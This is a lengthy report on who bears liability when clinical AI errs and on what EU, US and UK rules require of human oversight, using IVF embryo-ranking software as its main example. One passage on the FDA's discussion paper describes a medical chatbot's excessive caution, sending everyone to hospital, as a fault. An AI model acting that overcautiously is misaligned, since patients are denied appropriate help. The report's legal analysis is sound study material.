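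As for tracing, the embryologist knew how to use the program but not when it fails. The manager who set up the procedure may have known even less. Someone at the developer probably understood how sensitive the program was to camera settings, but didn't know how this clinic was using it. The knowledge was split among these people, and nobody had enough of it. At the grade-first clinic, the embryologist would have had their own opinion of both embryos and a reason to question the score.

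The test is useful because it covers more than the click itself, but it doesn't show how to divide responsibility after a failure. It also leaves unclear whose reasons count. The clinic had a good reason to save three minutes, and its procedure responded well to that reason. We have to decide separately that the patient's interest in the better embryo matters more.

The AMA published a governance framework on 13 October 2026 that comes closer to dividing responsibility. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The framework is not binding and concerns AI agents that perform clinical functions, but it can be applied to the embryologist's case.

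| | What they decided | What they could have known | How they could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryologist | To approve this recommendation | That the images had changed, if they had opened them | Grading the embryos by eye, for which the clinic allowed no time |
| Clinic's managers | To stop grading by eye | That staff would then catch few errors | Keeping the grading step, or retesting the program after any change to the camera |
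| Developer | How to train the program and what to warn about | That camera settings change | Making the program reject images unlike those it learned from |

On these facts, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers and the developer. If the managers had told staff to grade every embryo and the embryologist had skipped the grading to leave early, much more of it would fall on the embryologist, even though the software, the ranking and the click would be the same.

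### What a patient would have to prove

The legal questions are narrower than the philosophical ones. The details of the law vary by country and US state, but an injured patient can usually choose among a few kinds of claim.

| Claim | Against | What the patient must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The embryologist or doctor | They owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable professional, and caused her harm by doing so |
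| Vicarious liability | The clinic, as employer | An employee was negligent in the course of their work |
| The clinic's own negligence | The clinic | It was careless in choosing, testing or maintaining the program, or in training and supervising staff, and this caused her harm |
| Product liability | The developer or manufacturer | The product was defective and the defect caused her harm |

In a negligence claim, the court compares the embryologist with other competent embryologists. If most of them would have approved the same ranking, the embryologist probably wasn't negligent, even though the ranking was wrong. This standard of care can change, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that it may come to include AI. A doctor might then be negligent for ignoring a program that everyone else consults.

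Some evidence suggests that jurors already think this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor had received advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. That gives a cautious clinician another reason to accept such advice. But these were short written cases, and a real jury would hear days of evidence and argument.

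A claim against the clinic for its own carelessness fits the embryologist's case better, because the clinic removed the check. The Epic Sepsis Model, described earlier, shows how such a claim might arise elsewhere. According to *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, the FDA had not cleared the model, and only the hospitals' own governance applied to it. A hospital that relied on the model without testing it on its own patients would have to justify that decision. The difficulty for the clinic's patient is that most of the evidence of what the managers knew is in the clinic's internal records.

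In a product liability claim, the patient often has to prove only a defect, not carelessness. But one wrong ranking doesn't prove a defect, because no program is right every time. She would have to show that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or that the developer should have warned clinics about camera settings. US courts also disagree about whether software by itself counts as a product.

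Developers can try to protect themselves by contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, such a term will protect the developer even when the clinician can't use that authority effectively. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the AMA's October brief also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. A clinic that signed one could have to pay for the vendor's mistake.

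In 2021 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded about $15 million to five patients whose eggs or embryos had been in a storage tank that failed at Pacific Fertility Center. The jury assigned 90% of the responsibility to the tank's manufacturer, Chart, and 10% to the clinic. The tank had no AI, but the case shows that a court can divide responsibility between a machine's maker and the people who were supposed to watch it. Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says you "can't just hold the end user responsible".

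### The embryo that nobody transferred

The patients in San Francisco could show that a tank holding their eggs or embryos had failed. A patient whose clinic transferred the wrong embryo has a much harder case to make, because she has to prove what would have happened if the clinic had transferred the other one.

Civil courts usually require her to show that the mistake more likely than not caused her loss. In the example, the better embryo had a 45% chance of leading to a birth. She couldn't prove that figure, and even if she could, it would mean that she probably wouldn't have had a baby with the better embryo either. Her claim would fail, even though everyone agreed that the clinic had made a mistake.

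If 100 patients in her position all received the 30% embryo first and lost the other one, about 30 would have a baby and 70 would not. Of those 70, about 32 would have had a baby with the better embryo (0.45 × 70), but nobody could tell which ones. A court that took the cases one by one would reject all 70. If the better embryo's chance had been 55%, the same court would compensate all 70 in full, although the better embryo would also have failed for about 32 of them.

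Some courts avoid this by compensating patients for the lost chance itself. Many US states allow this in at least some malpractice cases, but England's highest court rejected it in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), as did Australia's in *Tabet v Gett* (2010). Paying for lost chances can also make a clinic pay for more harm than it caused. If each of the 70 women received 45% of a full award, the clinic would pay the equivalent of about 32 full awards. But its mistake reduced the number of births by only 15, from 45 to 30, because some women who had a baby from the weaker embryo would not have had one from the stronger.

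The patient also has to show that the software made a difference. In the Illingworth trial, the program and the embryologist agreed on the first choice for about two-thirds of the women in the software group. If that holds at her clinic, there is a good chance that an embryologist working alone would have chosen the same embryo. At the grade-first clinic, the record would show which embryo the embryologist had picked before seeing the score. At the default clinic, nobody made a separate choice to compare with the program's. A patient would therefore find it harder to sue a clinic that has stopped grading by eye.

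Even a patient who proves all of this must also show a loss the law recognises. If her other embryo is still in the freezer, she has lost mainly time. If the clinic has destroyed it, her claim depends on the legal status of embryos. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. IVF clinics in the state began to suspend treatment, and within weeks the legislature gave providers immunity from claims over damage to embryos. It still allowed civil claims against manufacturers of goods used in IVF, but limited compensation to the price of the affected cycle.

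### The Monash IVF settlement

The closest real case is a class action against the Australian fertility company Monash IVF. Barry Nilsson reports that more than 700 patients joined the action, which began in 2020. In August 2024 the company settled for A$56 million without admitting liability, an average of just under A$80,000 per patient before any legal costs.

The case was about Monash IVF's new test for checking an embryo's chromosomes, which avoided the usual biopsy by examining DNA outside the embryo's cells. The company promoted the test as superior because it carried less risk of damaging the embryo. The patients said it produced more false results and the company had not told them so. They also alleged that Monash IVF had told them to discard embryos and then used those embryos without proper consent.

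The case does not appear to have involved AI, because Barry Nilsson describes the test as genetic and discusses AI in embryo selection as a separate concern. But a clinic that adopts an AI program to rank embryos too early could face a very similar claim, since the patients' main complaint was that the company sold them a new method of judging embryos without disclosing how often it was wrong.

In a revised fact sheet, the company admitted that the test had matched the standard test's result only 75–85% of the time. If each result had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a patient with four embryos would have a 59% chance of at least one wrong result. This estimate is rough, because the standard test also makes mistakes. The test would have labelled some abnormal embryos as normal, which could lead to a failed transfer or a miscarriage. It would also have labelled some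 normal embryos as abnormal, and a patient might then have discarded the embryo that would have become her child.

A patient who sued alone couldn't have shown that a particular discarded embryo would have led to a birth. In a class action, lawyers can argue about the error rate across hundreds of patients, and if the case settles, no one has to prove what would have happened to each embryo. The complaint about disclosure also helps, because a patient can say she would have chosen the biopsy if the company had told her about the errors, even if she doesn't know what her embryo would have become. She would still need to connect that choice to some harm.

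None of this establishes who at Monash IVF was responsible, and no court will decide because the case was settled without an admission of liability. Individual embryologists are also hard to hold to account. Barry Nilsson notes that Australia, unlike New Zealand and the UK, does not regulate embryologists as health professionals, so they have no formal duty to keep their skills up to date. If software takes over part of their work, the clinic has to decide for itself whether they are still competent to check the software's output.

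### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union has made it easier to bring claims against developers. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly states that software is a product. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a later update that substantially changes a program can bring it under the new ones. Cognizant points out that a medical company that builds AI into its devices counts as a manufacturer under the directive and is liable as one.

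The patient must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once she has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

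Under another provision, a mistake by someone else that contributed to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient, so a developer could not lower her compensation by pointing out that an embryologist approved the ranking. It would have to pay her and then try to recover part of the money from the clinic. The manufacturer also can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, so a developer in Europe would get much less help from a licensing agreement than the one in Alabama did.

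IVF patients may benefit less than this suggests. The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. A failed transfer doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, and European countries differ on the legal status of embryos. A patient might do better by claiming for the depression that followed, or for the risks of another round of hormone injections and egg collection. It is also unclear whether the presumptions would help with a claim about an embryo that was never transferred. They were written for products that are hard to understand, but the patient's main difficulty is that even someone who understood the program perfectly wouldn't know what the other embryo would have done.

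The directive does not cover claims against the clinic or the embryologist for carelessness. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of these claims easier by letting courts presume a link between a person's fault and an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The loss matters less for decision support than it might seem, because the proposal's preamble said there was no need to cover harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The embryologist's click might have been enough to exclude the case. If the directive had passed, it would have given clinics and developers another reason to keep a person formally in charge of a decision the software had in effect already made.

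### Doctors, hospitals and developers

In the United States, the argument about who should pay intensified in autumn 2026. In August, the FDA had published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper sets no policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals replied that developers should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to find, according to Bettelheim.

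On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy that went beyond devices. It calls for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Vendors would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a product should be responsible for the resulting errors. The policy would also protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

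Developers have mostly responded to this question by discussing regulation. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current evaluation methods and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The US Chamber of Commerce's members include device manufacturers and AI developers as well as healthcare systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the FDA should judge the consequences of a wrong output partly by whether a person reviews the output before it affects the patient, and how qualified that reviewer is.

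This is reasonable up to a point, because a good reviewer does reduce risk. But if the FDA required less of a product because a clinician reviews its output, and the clinician caught only 40% of its errors, patients would lose some of the FDA's protection and get only part of the clinician's in return. If the clinician then took the blame for the other 60%, this would be exactly what Elish describes. A developer that wants to meet fewer requirements because its product has a reviewer should have to show how many errors reviewers catch when they use the product.

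The doctors' position has problems too. In January the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, commenting on Doctronic, said that physicians "must remain responsible for clinical decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). By November the organisation wanted them shielded from liability for some of those decisions. The two positions are compatible if doctors answer for their own judgement but not for defects they couldn't have detected, such as the software using an outdated diagnosis without showing it to them.

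The protection is harder to defend if it applies whatever the doctor does, because a doctor who could not be sued for following the advice or for rejecting it would have less reason to check it. Much depends on how lawmakers define "as intended". If the instructions say that the doctor must examine the scan before accepting the result, a doctor who didn't look has not used the product as intended and should not be protected. The instructions would also have to be realistic, or a developer could shift liability back to doctors by telling them to verify everything, knowing that they don't have the time.

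State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, have instead leaned toward holding physicians responsible. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. The AMA prefers shared liability, with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, was surprised by the boards' emphasis on physicians and thought that developers, and hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, should bear some of the liability.

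Ehrenfeld's rule seems the best of these, though it will often point to more than one party. In the embryologist's case, the developer could have prevented the error at every clinic by adding a check on image quality, and the clinic could have prevented it by keeping a grading step that took about three minutes. Making the embryologist pay would do little, because they controlled neither.

Doctors want developers and hospitals to pay for harm, hospitals want developers to do the monitoring, and some developers have contracts that leave the decision with doctors. Congress has not settled who is liable. Senator Bill Cassidy, who leaves the Senate at the end of the year, released a draft bill called the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October. It would only have the government hold a public meeting and propose recommendations on how to divide liability, according to Mintz.

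### Insurance for a chatbot

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI, which the company says holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company "will take the risk" whether or not the AI caused a problem (Salivio, 2026, *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors*).

This is better than a licensing agreement that leaves all responsibility with the doctor. A patient harmed by a bad renewal would have a company to claim against and an insurer with money to pay. A doctor currently approves every renewal too, so the patient could also claim against that doctor. In the pilot's last phase, most renewals would have no reviewing doctor, so the company's insurance would matter much more.

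Insurance premiums also reflect the expected cost of mistakes. At $4 per renewal, one successful $1 million claim in every 250,000 renewals would use up all the fees from those renewals. An insurer that expected claims at that rate would charge accordingly, giving the company a strong reason to escalate more of the doubtful cases. This works only if patients discover that a renewal harmed them and can prove it. A patient whose blood pressure drug had stopped being suitable might have a stroke a year after a chatbot renewed it and never connect the two.

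A promise in an interview is also not a contract, and it seems inconsistent with the disclaimer of malpractice liability that Utah's AI office wanted Doctronic to delete. An insurance policy pays only for the claims it covers, up to its limit. It can compensate a patient, but somebody at the company would still have to find out why the software renewed a drug that a hospital had stopped.

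## What do laws and regulators require of human oversight?

Rules on human oversight are meant to prevent harm, whereas liability law deals with harm that has already happened. They require makers and clinics to make sure a competent person can catch the machine's mistakes. The European Union has the most detailed rule, but it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The United States has no equivalent, though its device law exempts some software from regulation if, among other things, a clinician can check the basis of the software's advice.

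### Article 14, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" that develops an AI system and on the "deployer" that uses it, such as a hospital or clinic. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Most AI medical devices are high-risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, because they need an outside body's assessment before sale. An embryo-ranking program very probably is too, since EU device law covers products that support conception.

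The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule, requires stronger measures for systems that are riskier or more autonomous. The maker can build a measure into the product or specify one for the clinic to carry out. For example, an embryo ranker could automatically reject blurred images, or its instructions could tell embryologists to grade the embryos before seeing the scores.

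The maker must also supply the system in a form that lets the person overseeing it do five things. The examples below apply them to the IVF laboratory.

| The overseer must be able to | What the maker might supply | What the clinic would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | Its accuracy on embryos of similar quality, and an alert when the camera settings change | Staff who still look at the images |
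| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the training material and on the screen | Working conditions in which staff can act on the warning |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 9 does not mean a 90% chance, and a sign that two scores are too close to separate | Training on what the scores mean |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | A way to choose another embryo without extra steps | Authority to do so without asking a manager |
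| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | For an injection robot, a stop procedure that withdraws the needle from the egg | Someone close enough to use it in time |

The last duty is harder to meet than it looks. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the article, warns that a stop command can leave a system in an unsafe state. For example, if a robot stops with its needle inside an egg, the egg may not survive.

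Article 26 requires the clinic to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The clinic must follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system. If the clinic has reason to think the system poses a risk to patients, it must suspend use and tell the maker. The Act does not define "support". An embryologist who has 20 seconds to check a ranking arguably lacks support, but the clinic could reply that the Act sets no minimum time.

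Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that the provider enable people to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since flawed advice still misled the doctors trained in AI in the ChatGPT trial described earlier. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use can cause the bias.

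The default clinic could therefore meet much of the article's requirements with few changes. Its software would carry a warning and an override button, and its embryologist would have a training certificate and permission to disagree with the program. A strict regulator could still object that nobody oversees the program "effectively", but the article does not require evidence that reviewers catch any particular share of errors.

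The Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only for a separate list of uses that includes hiring and credit scoring. Deployers do not owe this duty to patients when a system is high-risk because it is a medical device.

### When will Article 14 apply to medical devices?

The original date for medical devices was 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 August 2028, through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards that makers need to show compliance were not ready. Article 26 also has the 2028 date.

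Makers and clinics already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the earlier requirement to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

Many products will remain exempt from Article 14 for years after 2028. The amended Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that lawfully marketing one unit also exempts later units of the same model. If a company sells its first embryo ranker in 2027 and never significantly changes the design, a private clinic could buy a copy in 2031 and neither the company nor the clinic would have to meet the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public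 authorities must comply by August 2030, and this deadline may apply to some public hospitals.

This gives companies a reason to avoid changing an old design. Medical software usually needs updates, so the exemption may not last long for most products. But a company with a significant safety improvement ready in late 2028 would have to weigh it against the cost of bringing the whole product under the Act.

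The European Commission can also limit Article 14, among other provisions, where device law already gives equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. By August 2027 it must adopt legal acts that specify where device law does so.

A pending reform of EU device law, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, would move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the law for each type of product is meant to incorporate them. The Omnibus made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. If the device reform passes as proposed and takes effect before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to a medical device.

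Makers would probably still face requirements like those in Article 14, because the general plan for Section B is to copy the design requirements into each product's own law. The clinic's duties under Article 26 are more likely to disappear. For machinery, the Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over, but not Article 26. The German Medical Association (2026) wants the EU to drop the move to Section B for medical devices, or else to write both the design requirements and Article 26 into device law.

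On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee took a position between the two. It supports removing requirements that appear in both laws and wants the Commission to write AI rules tailored to devices. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, it also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. That would address much of the German doctors' concern, but Parliament still has to agree on a final text with the EU's national governments.

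### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist, but if the decision uses health data, it needs the patient's explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

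The audit clinic would probably need explicit consent, because nobody approves its choice of embryo. The default clinic would argue that its embryologist decides, but European data protection authorities do not count a token gesture as human involvement. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, an embryo score that staff almost always approve might also be an automated decision. The comparison is imperfect, because in *SCHUFA* one company produced the score and another used it.

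### When is decision support a medical device?

In the United States, the FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from that definition. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a sensor or diagnostic test.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
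3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An embryo ranker fails the first condition because it analyses images, and an insulin controller fails it because it analyses a sensor's signal. A program that reads pharmacy records and advises a doctor on renewals could meet all four. If it issued the renewals itself, it would lose the exemption because it would no longer be advising a professional. Adding a reviewer can therefore exempt a product from FDA regulation, even if the reviewer catches few errors.

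The fourth condition depends on what the software is intended to allow, so a program that lists its reasons and sources can pass even if the doctor never opens the list. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to test whether a product supports independent review, and warns that a single marketing claim can change the product's regulatory status.

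The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. One reason was automation bias, since clinicians may be more likely to accept a single answer. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

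This makes some sense. If a patient needs one particular drug, adding two worse options to the screen would only satisfy the regulator. But the software has to judge that only one option is appropriate, and it can be wrong. A doctor who sees one confident recommendation then has less reason to check it.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (the kind behind chatbots), *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper does not address whether the FDA's existing powers would cover the ideas in it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices preceded the key guidance by several years, so formal policy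 could be a long way off.

The paper proposes to rate each function of a device on two axes. One is how far the function acts alone, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a heart-risk score.
- It gives information that directs someone to act, such as advice to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
- It takes action by itself.

The other axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose is high-risk, even though it is only information. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection would rank as less risky than software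 that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive a function is by its substance, so a company could not move it down the scale by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. A function might count as riskier if patients use it directly, because they are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end in an instruction. It would count excessive caution as a fault, because a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital also does harm.

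### Testing software like a doctor

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, so the FDA proposes to assess its competence. Medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors in much the same way, since doctors also qualify without facing every case they might meet.

The first stage would use standard tests to check, for example, whether the software recognises emergencies, calculates doses correctly, stays within its intended role and flags uncertainty. The next stage would test it in conditions closer to real care. Companies could run it on past patients' records, or run it alongside doctors without letting it affect treatment. They could also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases, or run a prospective trial. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence. The standard for comparison might be a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician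 in practice".

The analogy with doctors is reasonable but limited. A doctor who passes an examination has usually spent years treating patients under supervision. A bad doctor can harm only their own patients, while a program can make the same mistake in thousands of clinics on the same day. The answers to public tests may also have been in the program's training data, a problem that people who set medical exams try hard to avoid.

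The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

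Monitoring is a good substitute only when failures show up quickly. An insulin controller that starts giving too much produces low glucose readings within hours. A faulty camera that lowered a clinic's pregnancy rate from 47% to 42% would take much longer to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the clinic would need about 1,550 transfers before the fault and as many after it, which is about three years of data on each side at 500 transfers a year. A maker that pooled results from all its clinics could detect a fault affecting every clinic much sooner, but pooling would tend to hide a fault at one clinic. For embryo ranking, checking the images and repeating the standard tests would be far more useful than waiting for pregnancy results.

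### Three systems on the two axes

The FDA's paper covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to the embryo rankers and insulin controllers described here. Still, placing them on the paper's axes shows what its scheme captures.

| | How far it acts alone | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo ranker | Gives information, or directs action if it recommends one embryo. Acts by itself at the audit clinic | Usually limited to moderate if the clinic keeps the other embryos. Severe if it discards low-scoring ones |
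| Insulin controller | Acts by itself, within dose caps | Severe, because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness |
| Renewal agent | Acts under a doctor's supervision while a doctor approves each renewal. Acts by itself in later phases | Limited for some drugs, severe for others, such as blood thinners |

The insulin controller is in the most dangerous corner of the grid, but it is also the system with the best supporting evidence. A high position on the grid is therefore a reason to require strong evidence for a device, but not necessarily to forbid it.

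The embryo ranker and the renewal agent are harder to place because their positions depend on how people use them. A clinic could move the embryo ranker from limited to severe consequences by changing its rule on which embryos to freeze, without altering the software. Doctronic's renewal agent would move along the first axis when its doctors stopped approving renewals in advance. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists prescribing medication among the FDA's examples of fully autonomous action. The roughly 190 drugs the agent covers also fall at different points on the second axis, so a single rating for the whole product would be too strict for some or too lax for others.

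Covington notes that the FDA has not explained which generative AI functions count as devices, what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the agency's existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices.

### Can the FDA regulate software that practises medicine?

The AMA has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. That is close to the FDA's proposal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports the two axes in principle. The doctors' and developers' groups differ more on who should answer for errors and how much credit a product should get for having a human reviewer.

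The FDA regulates products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. A program that diagnoses a patient and prescribes a drug is a product doing a licensed person's work. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about how much new law the FDA would need. Lenz thinks the proposed tests before sale fit existing processes and that only the monitoring ideas may require new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly need changes to the statute. Lenz's view seems more persuasive on testing, because the FDA already asks device makers for laboratory tests and clinical studies. Requiring a company to keep re-examining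 an unchanged product for as long as it is on sale is a bigger step.

Even full FDA approval might not be enough for a renewal agent to prescribe legally. Federal law allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. A state waiver like Utah's can suspend the state's licensing rules but not that federal requirement, and it is debatable whether software with a state's permission counts as a licensed practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would settle this by letting AI prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

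### Congress and the states

Senator Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would, according to ExecutiveGov, let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The agency may lack that power now. The draft would also divide AI health products between the FDA and the federal office that oversees health records technology, apply closer scrutiny to higher-risk tools, and create a way to pay for AI tools. Comments closed on 1 December. Because Cassidy is leaving, another member would have to take up the draft in the next Congress.

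Lawmakers have gone further in requiring a human decision when insurers use AI. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim or request individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including software. A California law, SB 1120, has reserved such decisions for licensed clinicians since January 2025. In Congress, the proposed Doctors Not AI Act would apply a similar rule nationally and require insurers to tell patients whether AI played a part in a denial.

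These laws generally let insurers approve claims automatically. This makes sense because a reviewer who sees only proposed denials can correct wrong ones without the risk of overturning a correct approval. If the reviewer reverses a correct denial, the insurer pays for care the patient didn't need, which is usually less harmful than a patient going without necessary treatment.

A doctor who is supposed to review a claim may simply sign the denial. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Arizona's requirement of individual review and independent judgement seems to rule out that practice, but to check compliance, a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent and how often they disagreed with the software.

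### Who oversees a fertility laboratory?

In fertility care, one authority typically regulates the product and another regulates the clinic, if anybody does.

| | The software or robot | The clinic and laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA, as a medical device | No single federal licence. Some states license, and professional bodies run voluntary accreditation |
| United Kingdom | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects |
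| European Union | Approved private assessors, called notified bodies, under national device authorities | National authorities for human tissues and cells |
| Australia | Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) | An accreditation scheme, plus laws in some states |

The gap is widest in the United States. The FDA has device categories for software that assesses images of embryos and for the instruments embryologists use to inject eggs, so it can regulate both ranking programs and injection robots. It also regulates infection screening for egg and sperm donors. But the federal standards for clinical laboratories cover semen analysis, not egg injection or the culture and selection of embryos. A 1992 law requires clinics to report their success rates to the government, and it created a model programme for certifying embryo laboratories, which states need not adopt. In much of the country, no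 public authority is responsible for checking whether embryologists look at the embryos before they approve a ranking.

Britain comes closest to covering both the device and how clinics use it. The MHRA regulates AI medical devices as a type of software, and its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes the maker's "intended purpose" as a core principle. If a company sells a program to support embryologists and a clinic uses it to discard every embryo below a cut-off, the clinic has gone beyond that purpose. The HFEA is better placed than the MHRA to notice, because it inspects clinics. It also keeps a list of processes that clinics may use and considers applications to add new ones. ICSI is on the list, but it is less clear whether robotic ICSI would count as a new process.

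In the EU, a new regulation on human tissues and cells, including eggs, sperm and embryos, applies from August 2027. Authorities will have to assess how establishments process these materials, which gives them a way to examine a laboratory robot. The AI Act may be harder to apply to such a robot. If the AI is a component of the robot, its classification as high-risk can depend on whether its failure would endanger the health and safety of "persons or property". A robot that ruptures an egg has not clearly injured a person, and European countries differ on whether an egg is property. A regulator could argue that the failure endangers the woman's health because she would need more hormone injections and surgery to replace the egg, but the drafters do not seem to have had this case in mind.

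A ranking program that a clinic trains itself might not be subject to Article 14. EU device law lets health institutions make and use some devices in-house without an outside assessment, and a device counts as high-risk partly because it requires that assessment. Parliament's health committee wants more flexibility for in-house devices, which makes its proposal on human oversight in health institutions more important.

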